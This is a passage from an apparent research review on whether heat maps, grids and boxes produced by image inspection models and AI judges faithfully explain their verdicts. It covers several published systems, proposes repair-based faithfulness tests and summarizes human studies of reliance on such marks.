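| Backbone's attention | 0.862 | 0.030 |
| Retrained head's attention | 0.896 | 0.002 |
| Backbone's output compared with 60 normal photographs | 0.933 | −0.029 |

The last correlation excludes the defective blocks. The maps range from worse than chance to very good at finding defects, but none correlates appreciably with the changes in the score. Before the experiment, Lee had decided to treat any correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible. The result for the head's attention agrees with the other evidence that this attention hardly matters.

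The correlation for the backbone's attention is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a defect fills two of the 64 blocks, and a map ranks those two at the top, in the same order as the block test does, but ranks the other 62 in an order unrelated to the test. Although the map identifies exactly the blocks that matter, its expected rank correlation with the test is only about 0.09, because the arbitrary order of the other 62 dominates the calculation. The result shows that the backbone's attention isn't a reliable guide to how much each part of the photograph matters, but the attention may still mark the part that matters most.

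For the marketplace detector, Kuturin and colleagues removed the regions that a map ranked highest and checked whether the score fell further than it did for random noise. The backbone's attention would probably pass that test, because its highest-ranked blocks often contain the defect, and replacing the defect often reverses the verdict. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, but the removal test concentrates on the top of the ranking, while the other gives equal weight to all of it.

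### Three ways to recover a location

If the head's attention doesn't show operators where to look, a factory needs another way to show them. Lee tried asking the model, retraining its head, and reading the backbone.

To get a stated location, Lee added nine yes-or-no questions to the request, one for each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. The cell with the highest probability overlapped the defect in 78.4% of photographs, compared with 60.3% for always choosing the middle cell. Detection stayed the same. The resulting map scored 0.816, no better than a map that marks the whole object, and on another benchmark it did worse than the centre blob. A finer 8 by 8 grid only matched the blob.

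Retraining was more successful at finding defects. Lee pasted artificial defects into normal photographs from a different benchmark and trained the head to detect them, with a reward for attending to the pasted area. On MVTec AD, which was not used in this training, the head's attention scored 0.896, compared with 0.619 when it was trained without the reward. Learning to detect defects therefore did not by itself teach the head to attend to them.

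Retraining the head also made detection slightly worse. The detection score fell by 0.031 to 0.043 in three runs, but the intervals were too wide to show whether the loss exceeded Lee's limit of 0.03. Retraining on MVTec AD and testing on the other benchmark did not work, and in two of three runs the model also lost much of its ability to answer ordinary reading questions.

Retraining didn't produce a map that followed the verdict. The map's correlation with the block test was 0.002, even though Lee used the retrained head's own verdicts for the comparison. The attention went where the reward directed it, while the decision depended on the picture in much the same way as before, so the two agreed about the defect only in that both were related to it.

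Lee read the backbone without changing the model. The best single layer of its attention scored 0.888. Comparing its internal output with sixty normal photographs scored 0.933, the highest score Lee got from Clef-flash. Lee calls this an information test and doesn't present it as a readout of the decision. It shows that someone with sixty normal photographs could locate the defect from the backbone's output, but not that the head does so.

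A factory that only wants to find defects has better options. PatchCore, an older method that compares parts of a photograph with normal examples, scored 0.979 with sixteen normal photographs, and a version of WinCLIP, another detector, scored 0.964 with one. Either could draw the box while Clef-flash decided whether to reject the item. The operator would get a more accurate location, but the box would come from a model that wasn't used to make the decision.

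### A defect that Clef-flash could not detect

Lee also tested Clef-flash on MVTec LOCO AD, which includes logical anomalies, such as missing parts, as well as damage. Detection scored 0.710 for damage but only 0.466 for logical anomalies, slightly worse than guessing. This is unsurprising because the request named the product but didn't say what rule it should follow. A person who had never seen the product couldn't tell whether a box should hold two items or three.

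When Lee added a sentence describing the normal contents, the score for logical anomalies rose to 0.705, so the missing rule was a large part of the problem. But the model still wasn't usable for inspection, because at the default threshold it now rejected good products almost as often as faulty ones. It had become better at ranking products by how suspicious they were, but its probabilities couldn't be used to decide which ones to reject.

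### How detection, localization and dependence come apart

The two systems fail in different ways. Evidence that a whole photograph is fake may be spread across the frame, and the marketplace detector first achieved its high test score for a bad reason, by relying on something that had no location at all. Clef-flash usually relied on the defect, since its verdicts changed when Lee removed it. Its problem was the most obvious map, which came from a part of the model that hardly affected the verdict.

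These studies don't support a general judgment about attention. Attention rollout had the third-largest advantage in the removal test on the marketplace detector. In Clef-flash, the head's attention was worthless as an explanation, but the backbone's attention was at least good for finding defects. "The model's attention" can refer to several calculations in the same model, and we can learn little about the others from a map of one.

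They also suggest using PatchCore's map as a harder control than noise, edges or a blob. PatchCore finds defects without using Clef-flash. If we replaced the region that PatchCore marked, Clef-flash would probably change its verdict in many cases, and PatchCore's map would pass the rule that Kuturin and colleagues used. This would be good evidence that the verdict depended on the marked region. But a map computed from Clef-flash would have to do better than PatchCore's before its success counted as evidence about the method that produced it.

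A benchmark from October 2026 gave a similar result for time series. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network and stopped storage programs in a data storage system, while recording 171 measurements every minute. For three of the best detectors, they calculated how much each measurement contributed to the anomaly score and checked whether the measurements of the failed components ranked near the top.

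The rankings were close to random. When a single server failed, the three detectors scored 0.27, 0.17 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a random ranking scored 0.26. Five language models also did badly when asked to name one affected measurement, and the best was right less than 5% of the time.

The detectors failed to find the cause of the fault, but they may still have explained their scores correctly. The labels cover only the components that the researchers deliberately disrupted, while the failure of one server disturbs measurements throughout the system. If a detector's score rose mainly because other servers had become busier, an accurate breakdown would attribute the score mostly to their measurements and send an engineer to the wrong machine.

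## Judges trained to mark the fault they report

Clef-flash had not been trained to give a location, so Lee had to find ways to get one from it. Other developers train a judge from the start to mark the faults it finds, usually on images in which people have already marked them. This makes the marks more accurate, but the verdict may still not depend on the marked areas.

Du and colleagues built VIEScore2, an evaluator of generated images, by training an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model on about 38,000 examples from five sources. The largest source had both quality scores and marked defects, but another had only scores and a third had only outlines of defects. Each example therefore came with an instruction that named the outputs to produce, so the trained judge can give just a score or just a grid.

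In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the reference answers piece by piece. In the second, it wrote four answers for each image, and the training made the better ones more likely. The reward for an answer was

reward = overlap + 0.3 · score accuracy + 0.1 · format

Score accuracy is 1 minus a tenth of the error, so a score of 6 where the reference is 4 earns 0.8. Format is 1 if software can read the answer and 0 if it can't. Overlap compares the listed cells with the annotated ones:

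overlap = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

Here TP is the number of annotated cells that the judge listed, FN the number it missed, and FP the number it listed wrongly. If the annotators marked ten cells and the judge lists eight, six of them correctly, the overlap is 12 / (12 + 4 + 2), or 0.67. (Cells where the annotation was especially strong count double in TP and FN.)

The second stage raised the average intersection over union between the listed and annotated cells from 0.296 to 0.324. Another round of the first stage would have added only 0.001. But on 115 defect-free images from one collection, the judge marked defects in 63 before the second stage and in 85 after it, though it still marked none in 100 ordinary photographs. People often disagree about where the defects in generated images are, so the judge probably also learned some habits of particular annotators.

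### "Driven by"

A small program then uses fixed rules to turn the scores and cells into sentences. It groups neighbouring cells, describes the three largest groups, and labels each score low, moderate or high. For a picture generated from the prompt "A king playing smash with his servants", the judge gave perceptual quality 4 out of 10. The program wrote that quality was low, "driven by extensive visual artifacts in the center", and then listed the other places.

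Du and colleagues call these explanations faithful to the predictions "by construction", and they are, in the sense that the program can't add a defect or change a number. But "driven by" is a claim about how the score was produced, and the program has no information about that. It would output the same sentence if one model had produced the score and another the grid.

The order of the output makes the claim harder to defend. VIEScore2 writes the score before the list of cells, and each piece of text it writes can depend only on what precedes it, so the list can't have influenced the score. The score may have influenced the list, or both may come from something the model had already worked out from the picture. In the second case, the defects in the centre may well have lowered the score, but the grid would be a separate report of them.

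In one of the paper's failure cases, the judge's two outputs disagree. The judge gave an image 9 out of 10 for perceptual quality and then marked cells in an area spanning a quarter of the picture. The program reported that quality was high and that the grid flagged problems in the centre. Whatever led the judge to mark those cells hardly lowered its score.

### Rewarding the location alone

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Du and colleagues repeated the second stage with some of them removed. The score correlation in the table is the rank correlation between the judge's overall scores and people's ratings on 900 images.

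| Training | Intersection over union with annotated cells | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.296 | 0.596 |
| Overlap reward only | 0.320 | 0.601 |
| Overlap and format | 0.323 | 0.596 |
| Overlap, format and score | 0.324 | 0.601 |

Rewarding overlap alone gave the same score correlation as the full reward. Du and colleagues reasonably conclude that the reward for accurate scores made no measurable difference to scoring. Because the grid improved while the scores stayed about as good as before, a reader might also conclude that the grid and the score are unrelated.

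That doesn't follow. The model may have been basing its scores on the defects all along, and the second stage may only have taught it to give the row and column numbers of defects it could already detect. This would make it better at reporting where the defects are without changing how it scores.

A correlation over 900 images can also stay the same while many of the individual scores change. Similarly, the overall correlation barely moved between the first stage and the full training, while the correlation for perceptual quality fell from 0.580 to 0.558 and that for how well the picture matched its prompt rose from 0.532 to 0.564.

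The result also does not show that the grid supports the score. The model had learned to score in the first stage, and the second stage used only 2,400 examples, which may have been too few to change that skill. The scores could therefore have stayed accurate without a reward of their own even if better locations did not help.

Neither reward requires the score to depend on the cells, whereas EviDet's training penalized the detector if its verdict stayed the same without the marked patches.

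### Marking before scoring

A judge that marks faults before scoring can, in principle, use those marks to decide the score. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator that works in this order in *ImageDoctor*. It lists boxes around the areas of the image that need attention, then writes a paragraph or so of reasoning, and then gives four scores, for plausibility, aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall impression.

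They tested how much the boxes and the reasoning helped. At an intermediate stage of training, the average correlation with people's scores was 0.720, compared with 0.714 for a version trained without the boxes and 0.708 for one trained without the reasoning. For uses where only the scores matter, they also tried replacing both steps with a fixed phrase in the finished model, and the correlation fell from 0.741 to 0.729.

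The judge scores almost as well when it never writes down where the faults are, so the boxes apparently add little to what it can get from the picture directly. The scores might still depend on the boxes when there are any. This is easy to test because the boxes come first. One can replace them with boxes from another picture, let the model continue from there, and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the boxes are not part of the reason for the score. If they do, the score depends on what the judge wrote, though what it wrote may still not depend on the right part of the image.

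ImageDoctor also produces heat maps as a separate output. After the scores, the language model ends its answer with a special marker for each map, and a small additional network combines the marker with image features to draw the map. Training without the boxes reduced the correlation between the prompt-mismatch maps and human annotations from 0.224 to 0.160. This was a much larger relative loss than for the scores, so marking regions first seems to have improved the maps more than the judgments.

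### Reasons written after the verdict

ImageDoctor learned to write its reasoning from examples by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the human annotators had left scores and marked regions but no explanations. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini each picture with the marked regions outlined and the human scores attached. They asked it to "articulate a plausible step-by-step reasoning that would lead to the given scores", in the voice of the original evaluator. They also told it to write as if it had seen only the picture and to end each paragraph with the score.

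In the training examples, an annotator gave the score first and Gemini supplied the reasons afterwards. ImageDoctor learned to write the reasons first, as if they led to the score. This procedure could not reveal why the annotator had given a picture 0.4. If she disliked the colours but Gemini detected a twisted hand, the example trained the model to write about the hand. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, where a system learns to write the explanations people expect. The later reinforcement learning rewarded accurate boxes, scores and heat maps, but didn't check whether the reasoning had anything to do with the scores.

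Gemini could see the marked regions, and many of its descriptions of the faults are probably still accurate. But those descriptions are evidence about the picture, while the phrase "Therefore, I give it a score of" implies that the faults led the judge to its score, which the training data never supported.

Zhang and colleagues trained Structured Defect Grounding (SDG) on SDG-30K, their collection of generated images. It gives more detail about each fault than the other two systems, labeling every box with a type (artifact or mismatch with the prompt), a description and an importance from 1 to 100. In one example, the prompt was for a ballerina doing an upside-down star jump on a skateboard. SDG put a box with an importance of 95 around the dancer because she was standing upright, and boxes with an importance of 22 around her two malformed hands.

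A reader couldn't have identified the fault from a bare box around the dancer, since nothing is wrong with how she looks. The description gives both the relevant feature and the standard it violates. The importance also indicates that the pose matters much more than the fingers, which a grid of equally marked cells can't show.

Another advantage of SDG is that it doesn't give the picture an overall score that could conflict with its boxes. In the evaluation, a picture counts as having an artifact if SDG drew at least one artifact box. If a shop rejected every picture with a box of importance 70 or more, it could correctly cite that box as the reason for the rejection, because the rule uses nothing else. That still wouldn't explain why SDG drew the box. SDG might tend to mark hands because hands in generated images are so often malformed, regardless of how this particular hand looks.

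The descriptions and importance scores again came partly from another model. Annotators drew the boxes and wrote short notes in Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro then expanded the notes into English descriptions, assigned the importance scores and wrote a chain of reasoning that ends in the boxes. It received the boxes in advance, with instructions never to mention them and to "behave as if you discovered the issues independently", so the reasoning reconstructs a discovery that Gemini never made. The importance scores agree fairly well with human opinion. People who later rated 500 of the defects without seeing Gemini's ratings chose the same one of five levels 64.8% of the time and were within one level 97.2% of the time.

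When Zhang and colleagues trained a version without that reasoning, the F1 score for artifact boxes rose from 0.263 to 0.288, but the score for mismatches with the prompt fell from 0.387 to 0.352. Writing down what the prompt asks for may help the system notice that something is missing or wrong. The written steps were evidently not what led it to the boxes for artifacts such as fused fingers and warped faces.

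Their test of the descriptions is also weaker than it looks. When a predicted artifact box overlapped an annotated one at least slightly, they measured how similar the two descriptions were. SDG scored 0.904 out of 1, but GPT-5.4, which had no training on this task and placed artifact boxes poorly, scored 0.868. Any two descriptions of a damaged hand will resemble each other, so a high score doesn't show that the system identified the particular fault.

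### A heat map from another part of the judge

Some judges reach a verdict by two routes but show the user a map of only one. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) presents one such judge, a factory inspection model called CONVAD. One branch estimates how strongly a photograph shows each of a few dozen concepts, such as "hole", "dark interior" or "uneven tone". It multiplies each estimate by a weight to get that concept's contribution, then combines the contributions into an anomaly score. The judge can therefore list the concepts that contributed most to this score.

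The second branch is a network trained only on photographs of normal items to imitate the first branch's internal features, so it imitates them badly where something is unfamiliar. The heat map shows how far the two networks differ at each point, and its highest value is the second branch's score. CONVAD then merges this score with the first branch's.

Suppose the concept branch gives a mug a high score, mainly because of "surface discontinuity", and the heat map is brightest at the shop sticker. A person who sees both will assume that the sticker is the discontinuity. The second network imitates the first, which Stropeni and colleagues expect to encourage agreement between their outputs. But the system doesn't assign locations to concepts, so its output can't confirm that the sticker is the discontinuity.

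The gap is easy to see when a user corrects one of the judge's concepts, a feature that Stropeni and colleagues value for another reason. If the judge wrongly detects a hole, the user can correct that concept, and the concept branch recalculates its score. The heat map doesn't change, because the judge computes it from features that come before the concepts. The same heat map can therefore accompany two different scores from the concept branch, and possibly two different verdicts.

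The concept list is the better explanation of that branch's score, because the score is the sum of the list's entries. But a concept's name is only as reliable as its training labels. These labels came from a vision-language model, which was given the type of defect, and they agreed with a manual check 91.3% of the time.

### Training a model to have a better map

The judges described so far learned to output a location. Researchers can also read a map out of a model and train the model until the map looks right. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer questions about pictures. It used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the picture needed for the answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third equal to the share of its map that fell inside the box.

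They needed a map that was cheap enough to compute for every training answer. In a transformer, each layer adds something to a running list of numbers, and the final step turns that list into a score for each possible next word. Part of what the attention heads add comes straight from patches of the image. The map gives each patch p the total of these direct contributions to the word that the model wrote:

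c_p = Σ_l Σ_j α_{l,j,p} · (v_{l,j,p} · e)

Here α is the weight that head j in layer l gives to the patch, v is what the head copies from it, and e is the direction that raises the score of that word. The method ignores negative totals. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, it also multiplies the attention from the reasoning to the picture by the attention from the answer to the reasoning, so a patch gets credit only for information that passed through the reasoning.

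The map leaves out the influence a patch can have on the answer through other patches or words, as well as other calculations in the layers. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the most faithful map available. In deletion tests it did as well as or better than several established methods, but they ran those tests on a model that hadn't been trained with the new reward. The map may be less informative after the model has been rewarded for improving it.

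The training improved the map. On test questions, the highest point fell inside the human box 38.6% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the original model. Similar training without the map reward reached 32.6%, so more than half of the gain didn't require rewarding the map.

The rest may mean that the model now takes more of its evidence from inside the box. It may also mean that the model has rearranged its direct contributions to satisfy the reward while still getting the decisive information by routes that the map leaves out. Something like the second happened when Lee retrained Clef-flash, whose attention moved to the defects without tracking what mattered to the verdict.

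The evidence from Saliency-R1 slightly favours the first interpretation. The model did 1.5% better on average across nine tests of visual understanding with the map reward than without it. A version rewarded only for its map, and not for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full version. A purely cosmetic change to the map would be unlikely to have these effects.

Gong and colleagues also added noise to the pictures, either inside the box or outside it. Noise inside the box reduced the trained model's accuracy more than the original's, as we would expect if the trained model relied more on that area. Their figures don't support their claim that noise outside the box reduced its accuracy less than the original's, since the trained model lost at least as many percentage points as the original in every noise condition. Some of the difference inside the box may therefore reflect greater sensitivity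 to noise in general.

A model's answer may not depend on the part of a picture it selects, even when it zooms in and receives the enlarged crop as new input before answering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, found that DeepEyes, a model of this type, answered 89.1% of questions about small visual details correctly, but only 57% of its crops were accurate. It had the whole picture as well as the crops, so it could often answer without a useful one. They then rewarded crops that overlap a reference box, which made the crops more accurate. But this is the same kind of reward again, and a model could learn to make the expected crop and still answer from the full picture.

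### Repairing the marked region

One experiment would address most of these doubts, whether the mark is a grid cell, a box or a map. An experimenter would repair only the region that the judge marked and have the judge score the result. They would then go back to the original, make a similar repair somewhere else, and have the judge score that version too.

Suppose a judge gives a generated picture 4 out of 10 and marks a malformed hand. The picture also contains a shop sign with garbled lettering. We can measure the effect of the mark as

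effect = score after repairing the hand − score after the control repair

As the simplest control, we redraw a faultless area of about the same size with the same editing software, because the software may leave the picture slightly smoother or sharper, which may itself raise the score. If the score is 7 after the hand is repaired and 4 after the control, the score depended on the hand.

Repairing the sign is a more demanding control. If repairing the hand raises the score to 5 and repairing the sign raises it to 8, then the judge marked a real fault but left out the main reason for its score. Overlap with human annotations wouldn't reveal this, since an annotator would have marked the hand too.

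It also helps to have the judge mark the repaired picture. If the score rises but the judge still marks the hand, which now looks normal, it may be marking hands whether or not they have a fault. If the mark disappears but the score stays at 4, the judge can find the fault but doesn't lower the score for it. A table that reports the average accuracy of scores and locations separately would not show either problem.

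Lee came close to this experiment by replacing defects with matching blocks from normal photographs, but used people's annotations to choose which areas to replace. To test a judge's own marks, we have to repair the areas it marked, including those it marked wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues did start from the system's own marks. They gave an image editor each picture with SDG's boxes and descriptions, then ran SDG on the edited picture. The table compares this with an editor guided by ImageDoctor's heat maps and an editor given only the original prompt.

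| Guidance for the editor | Fall in number of boxes | Fall in total importance |
|---|---|---|
| SDG's boxes and descriptions | 37.6% | 42.4% |
| ImageDoctor's heat maps | 25.8% | 30.4% |
| The prompt only | 30.7% | 34.2% |

SDG responds to changes in the picture, which is reassuring. But most of the fall also occurred when the editor had no locations, so it can't be due specifically to repairs at the marked places. The editor was free to improve other parts of the picture, and there was no comparison in which it repaired an unmarked region instead. SDG was also grading edits that followed its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that the totals don't rule out a tendency to keep marking hands or faces. Testing for that would require comparing the boxes before and after each repair.

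The experiment would need a small change for Saliency-R1, because the model answers questions instead of grading pictures. If the question is about the colour of a cup, we can recolour the cup inside the box and, as a control, something outside it. Running this test before and after training would show whether the reward changed what the model uses to answer. If the answers match the cup's new colour equally often both times, but the map has moved towards the cup, then training has changed the map and not what the model uses.

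### Pointing to a passage or a step

Part of this is easier with text. If an experimenter puts an error into a sound text, the original is the repaired version. With an image, someone has to make the repaired version, and the editing may leave traces.

In a 2026 experiment with altered texts, judges that flagged an error cited the altered passage between 94.0% and 98.5% of the time. This is far higher than most of the agreement between boxes on generated images, partly because the location of an error is less open to dispute when someone inserted it deliberately. The percentages cover only texts in which a judge flagged something, so they don't count the errors it missed.

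An experimenter can test whether such a citation also gives the reason for the verdict by having the judge assess the original as well. Suppose a report states that a bridge opened in 1932, and the experimenter changes this to 1923. If the judge accepts the original and rejects the altered version, the changed date caused the rejection, and a judge that cites the date has given the right reason. If it rejects both versions, it had some other objection, and the date may just be the easiest mistake to quote. As a control, the experimenter could make a change elsewhere that introduces no error, such as rewording a sentence.

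Even a correct citation can leave the objection unclear. The judge may have rejected the date because it doesn't match the bridge's actual opening date, or because another paragraph gives 1925 as the year construction began. Someone correcting the report would want to know which, since in the second case the error could be in the other paragraph.

A 2026 test measured this problem in a judge that examines the steps of software agents. The judge located 257 of 300 faults (86%) but named the wrong type for 74 of them. It got both the location and the type right for 183 faults, or 61%.

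Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file at step 12. The judge might report that the agent misread the customer's request, when the agent actually understood the request and ignored a rule against deleting files. Both descriptions point to step 12, and the deletion was a mistake either way. But a developer who believes the judge will rewrite the instructions for interpreting requests, and the agent will keep breaking the rule.

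Some of the 74 errors may be less serious than this, because categories of fault can overlap and two people might reasonably label the same step differently. A wrong label also doesn't prove that the judge flagged the step for a bad reason. It may have responded to the right feature but mislabeled it.

The repair experiment could help distinguish these cases. We could change step 12 so that the agent asks permission before deleting the file, leave its reading of the request unchanged, and run the judge on the new record. If the judge now accepts the step, it was responding to the broken rule, whatever it called the fault. The later steps have to fit the new step 12, so it would be best to restart the agent from there. As a control, we could restart it from the same point without correcting the fault, because rerunning the agent may change the later steps anyway.

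## What people can do with a marked region

A developer can repair a marked region and run the judge again, but most people who see a mark can't. A factory worker has a few seconds to accept or scrap a part, and a seller whose photograph was removed from a marketplace sees only the platform's message.

An operator needs to find the fault, so any mark on it will do, even one from a different model. An auditor needs to know what the model relies on so they can predict which inputs it will get wrong. An appellant, someone contesting a rejection, needs to know the rule behind it and the fact that supposedly breaks that rule. Suppose model B rejects a mug because of its sticker but draws a box around the scratch on the handle. The box helps the operator find the scratch, misleads the auditor about what the model relies on, and shows the appellant a fact but not the rule it supposedly breaks.

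### Finding a fault that anyone can see

The best evidence that marks help operators comes from a Siemens factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 workers each inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI model's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of suspected defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heat map.

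The table gives average percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people judged correctly and the share of sound items that they judged correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
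| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The workers improved on every measure and still took about five seconds per board. People recruited online, with no factory experience, gained almost as much from the maps (6.3 points of balanced accuracy, compared with the workers' 7.7). This makes sense if the map mainly helps people find where to look. Someone who compares the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board can see that a component is missing without knowing much about circuit boards.

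Senoner and colleagues describe the map as an explanation of the score that makes the same information more accessible. But the map also shows where on a crowded board to look, which a score of 60 doesn't, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of explaining the score from the benefit of pointing at the defect. A third group, given the same score and a map from an unrelated defect finder such as PatchCore, could have separated them. If that group had done just as well, the workers wouldn't have needed an explanation of the score.

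The radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without the map. They improved only on healthy lungs, correctly clearing about 77% with the map and 68% without it (inferred from the figures in the table).

Eye tracking shows the saving in search time more directly. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around possible lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, and all three gave more correct answers. However, they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, partly because they looked at more of the lungs. The boxes helped them find the lesion quickly but didn't make them faster overall. (All three read with the boxes first,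 so some of the difference may be due to practice.)

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) found that AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer on mammograms. With AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study involved 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. The software gave suspicion scores for regions, and the study compared it with reading without AI, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the locations.

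### When the viewer can't check the mark

People can easily check a marked component against a picture of a faultless board. They often have no such standard for comparison, and then a mark helps them much less.

By 2021, researchers had rarely tested whether heat maps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people online to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw three similar training photographs from the predicted class. One type of heat map was made without using the classifier, by a program that highlights the most prominent object. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

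| Shown with the label | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

(Extremal perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's score high.)

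About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so always answering "wrong" would have scored about 67%. None of the heat maps raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and on dog breeds extremal perturbation made people significantly worse. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. A map that covers a dog's body can't help someone who doesn't know how the breeds differ.

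Heat maps did better on ordinary photographs. Half of the wrong labels came from photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. When they left those out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time on everyday categories, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. But the map that did not depend on the classifier also helped, so some of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object.

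Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps with better localization scores helped people more. For Grad-CAM on everyday categories, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with the pointing game and 0.22 with intersection over union. For every other combination of map and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These results are weak support for choosing a map by its localization score. They aren't strong evidence against doing so, because some photographs had only a few viewers, and chance differences between viewers would hide a real relationship. The study used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correlations don't measure how well people catch mistakes.

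A moderator reviewing a suspected fake often has no original to compare it with. In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and detectors pick out the same parts of an image. They showed 100 people a set of 52 generated images and asked them to click on one or two places that looked artificial and explain why. They then turned the clicks into a map for each image and compared it with 16 kinds of attribution map for four detectors.

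In pictures of people, participants mostly clicked on the person, especially the face and hands. The detectors' maps agreed best with the clicks in pictures without people. Poletti and colleagues also made separate maps for each kind of reason participants gave. The highest cosine similarity for any detector's map was 0.22 for nonsensical writing and 0.29 for errors in perspective or lighting, compared with 0.47 for all complaints about visual quality together. The researchers suggest that the detectors combine many low-level features instead of looking for one recognizable flaw.

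Part of that drop may come from how cosine similarity is calculated. If clicks cover a share *p* of the picture evenly, a uniformly grey map has a cosine similarity of √*p* with them, which is 0.5 when the clicks cover a quarter of the picture and 0.2 when they cover 4%. Clicks about a single kind of flaw cover less of the picture, so similarity would fall even if the detectors used that flaw as much as any other.

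If detectors do use different evidence from people, a moderator may look at a faithful mark and see nothing wrong. Choosing a map that agrees better with people would hide this problem without solving it. Poletti and colleagues look for the map most similar to the clicks because, they say, earlier publications had already established that all 16 methods are faithful. But one of the 16, EigenCAM, did worse than a grey map when Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested it on a network that couldn't use part of the picture.

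*LayLens* (2025) describes a tool meant to supply the missing comparison by showing a suspected deepfake beside a reconstruction of what the original might have looked like. In a survey, 15 people used it on ten manipulated images each and found the comparison helpful 69.3% of the time. Afterward, 80% said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. But every image was manipulated, so the survey couldn't show whether the tool would also lead people to think a genuine photograph was fake. Software can produce a slightly different "original" for a genuine photograph too, so the reconstruction isn't evidence in the way that a picture of a faultless circuit board is. The marketplace detector had no user study.

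### Convincing marks on wrong verdicts

The last row of the Siemens table shows that factory workers with heat maps overruled more of the AI's wrong verdicts than those without them, but radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. Senoner and colleagues explain their results by saying that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory. The evidence on this point is limited in both experiments because, judging by its accuracy when working alone, the AI made just five mistakes on the 200 circuit boards and five on the 50 X-rays.

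Matsumoto and colleagues deliberately drew misleading boxes on 12 X-rays without lesions, around things that doctors sometimes mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs. The three radiologists judged 12, 7 and 12 of these images correctly without the boxes, and 11, 2 and 10 with them. No model had produced the boxes, so a rectangle and the belief that it came from an AI were enough to lower their accuracy.

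The second radiologist also seems to have taken a missing box to mean that the image was healthy. On another 12 images, which had a lesion but no box, this reader was right 8 times in the session without boxes and only twice in the session with them, while the other two did slightly better. The second radiologist was also by far the fastest, typically spending about 5 seconds on an image with a correct box while the others spent more than 13. Three readers are too few to establish a pattern, but people are most likely to rely on a mark instead of inspecting the image themselves when they are in a hurry.

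Studies of clinicians have tested whether explanations increase trust much more often than whether that trust is deserved. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 such studies. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI advice. Two of these found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both improvements came from systems designed to make clinicians stop and think, for example by presenting contrasting explanations. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of the cases it had been set up to misclassify.

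The review's more favourable totals need careful reading. It counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved decisions. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, then to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues also rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they included so few clinicians.

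A mark may be especially hard to question when the viewer already agrees with the verdict. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with written reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture of a social situation, a model's moral judgment of it, and an explanation that sometimes contained a planted error. People who agreed with the judgment were less likely to report an error, though the influence could run the other way, since noticing an error is a reason to disagree. Participants reported 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. When the explanation used confident language, they caught fewer errors but trusted the system no less.

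These percentages are for sentences and may not carry over to marks. But model B's box around the scratch misleads in the way people noticed least often, by conveying only true information while leaving out the sticker. The more sensible such boxes look, the less likely people are to ask what they leave out, which is part of why Jin and colleagues oppose training explanations to be plausible.

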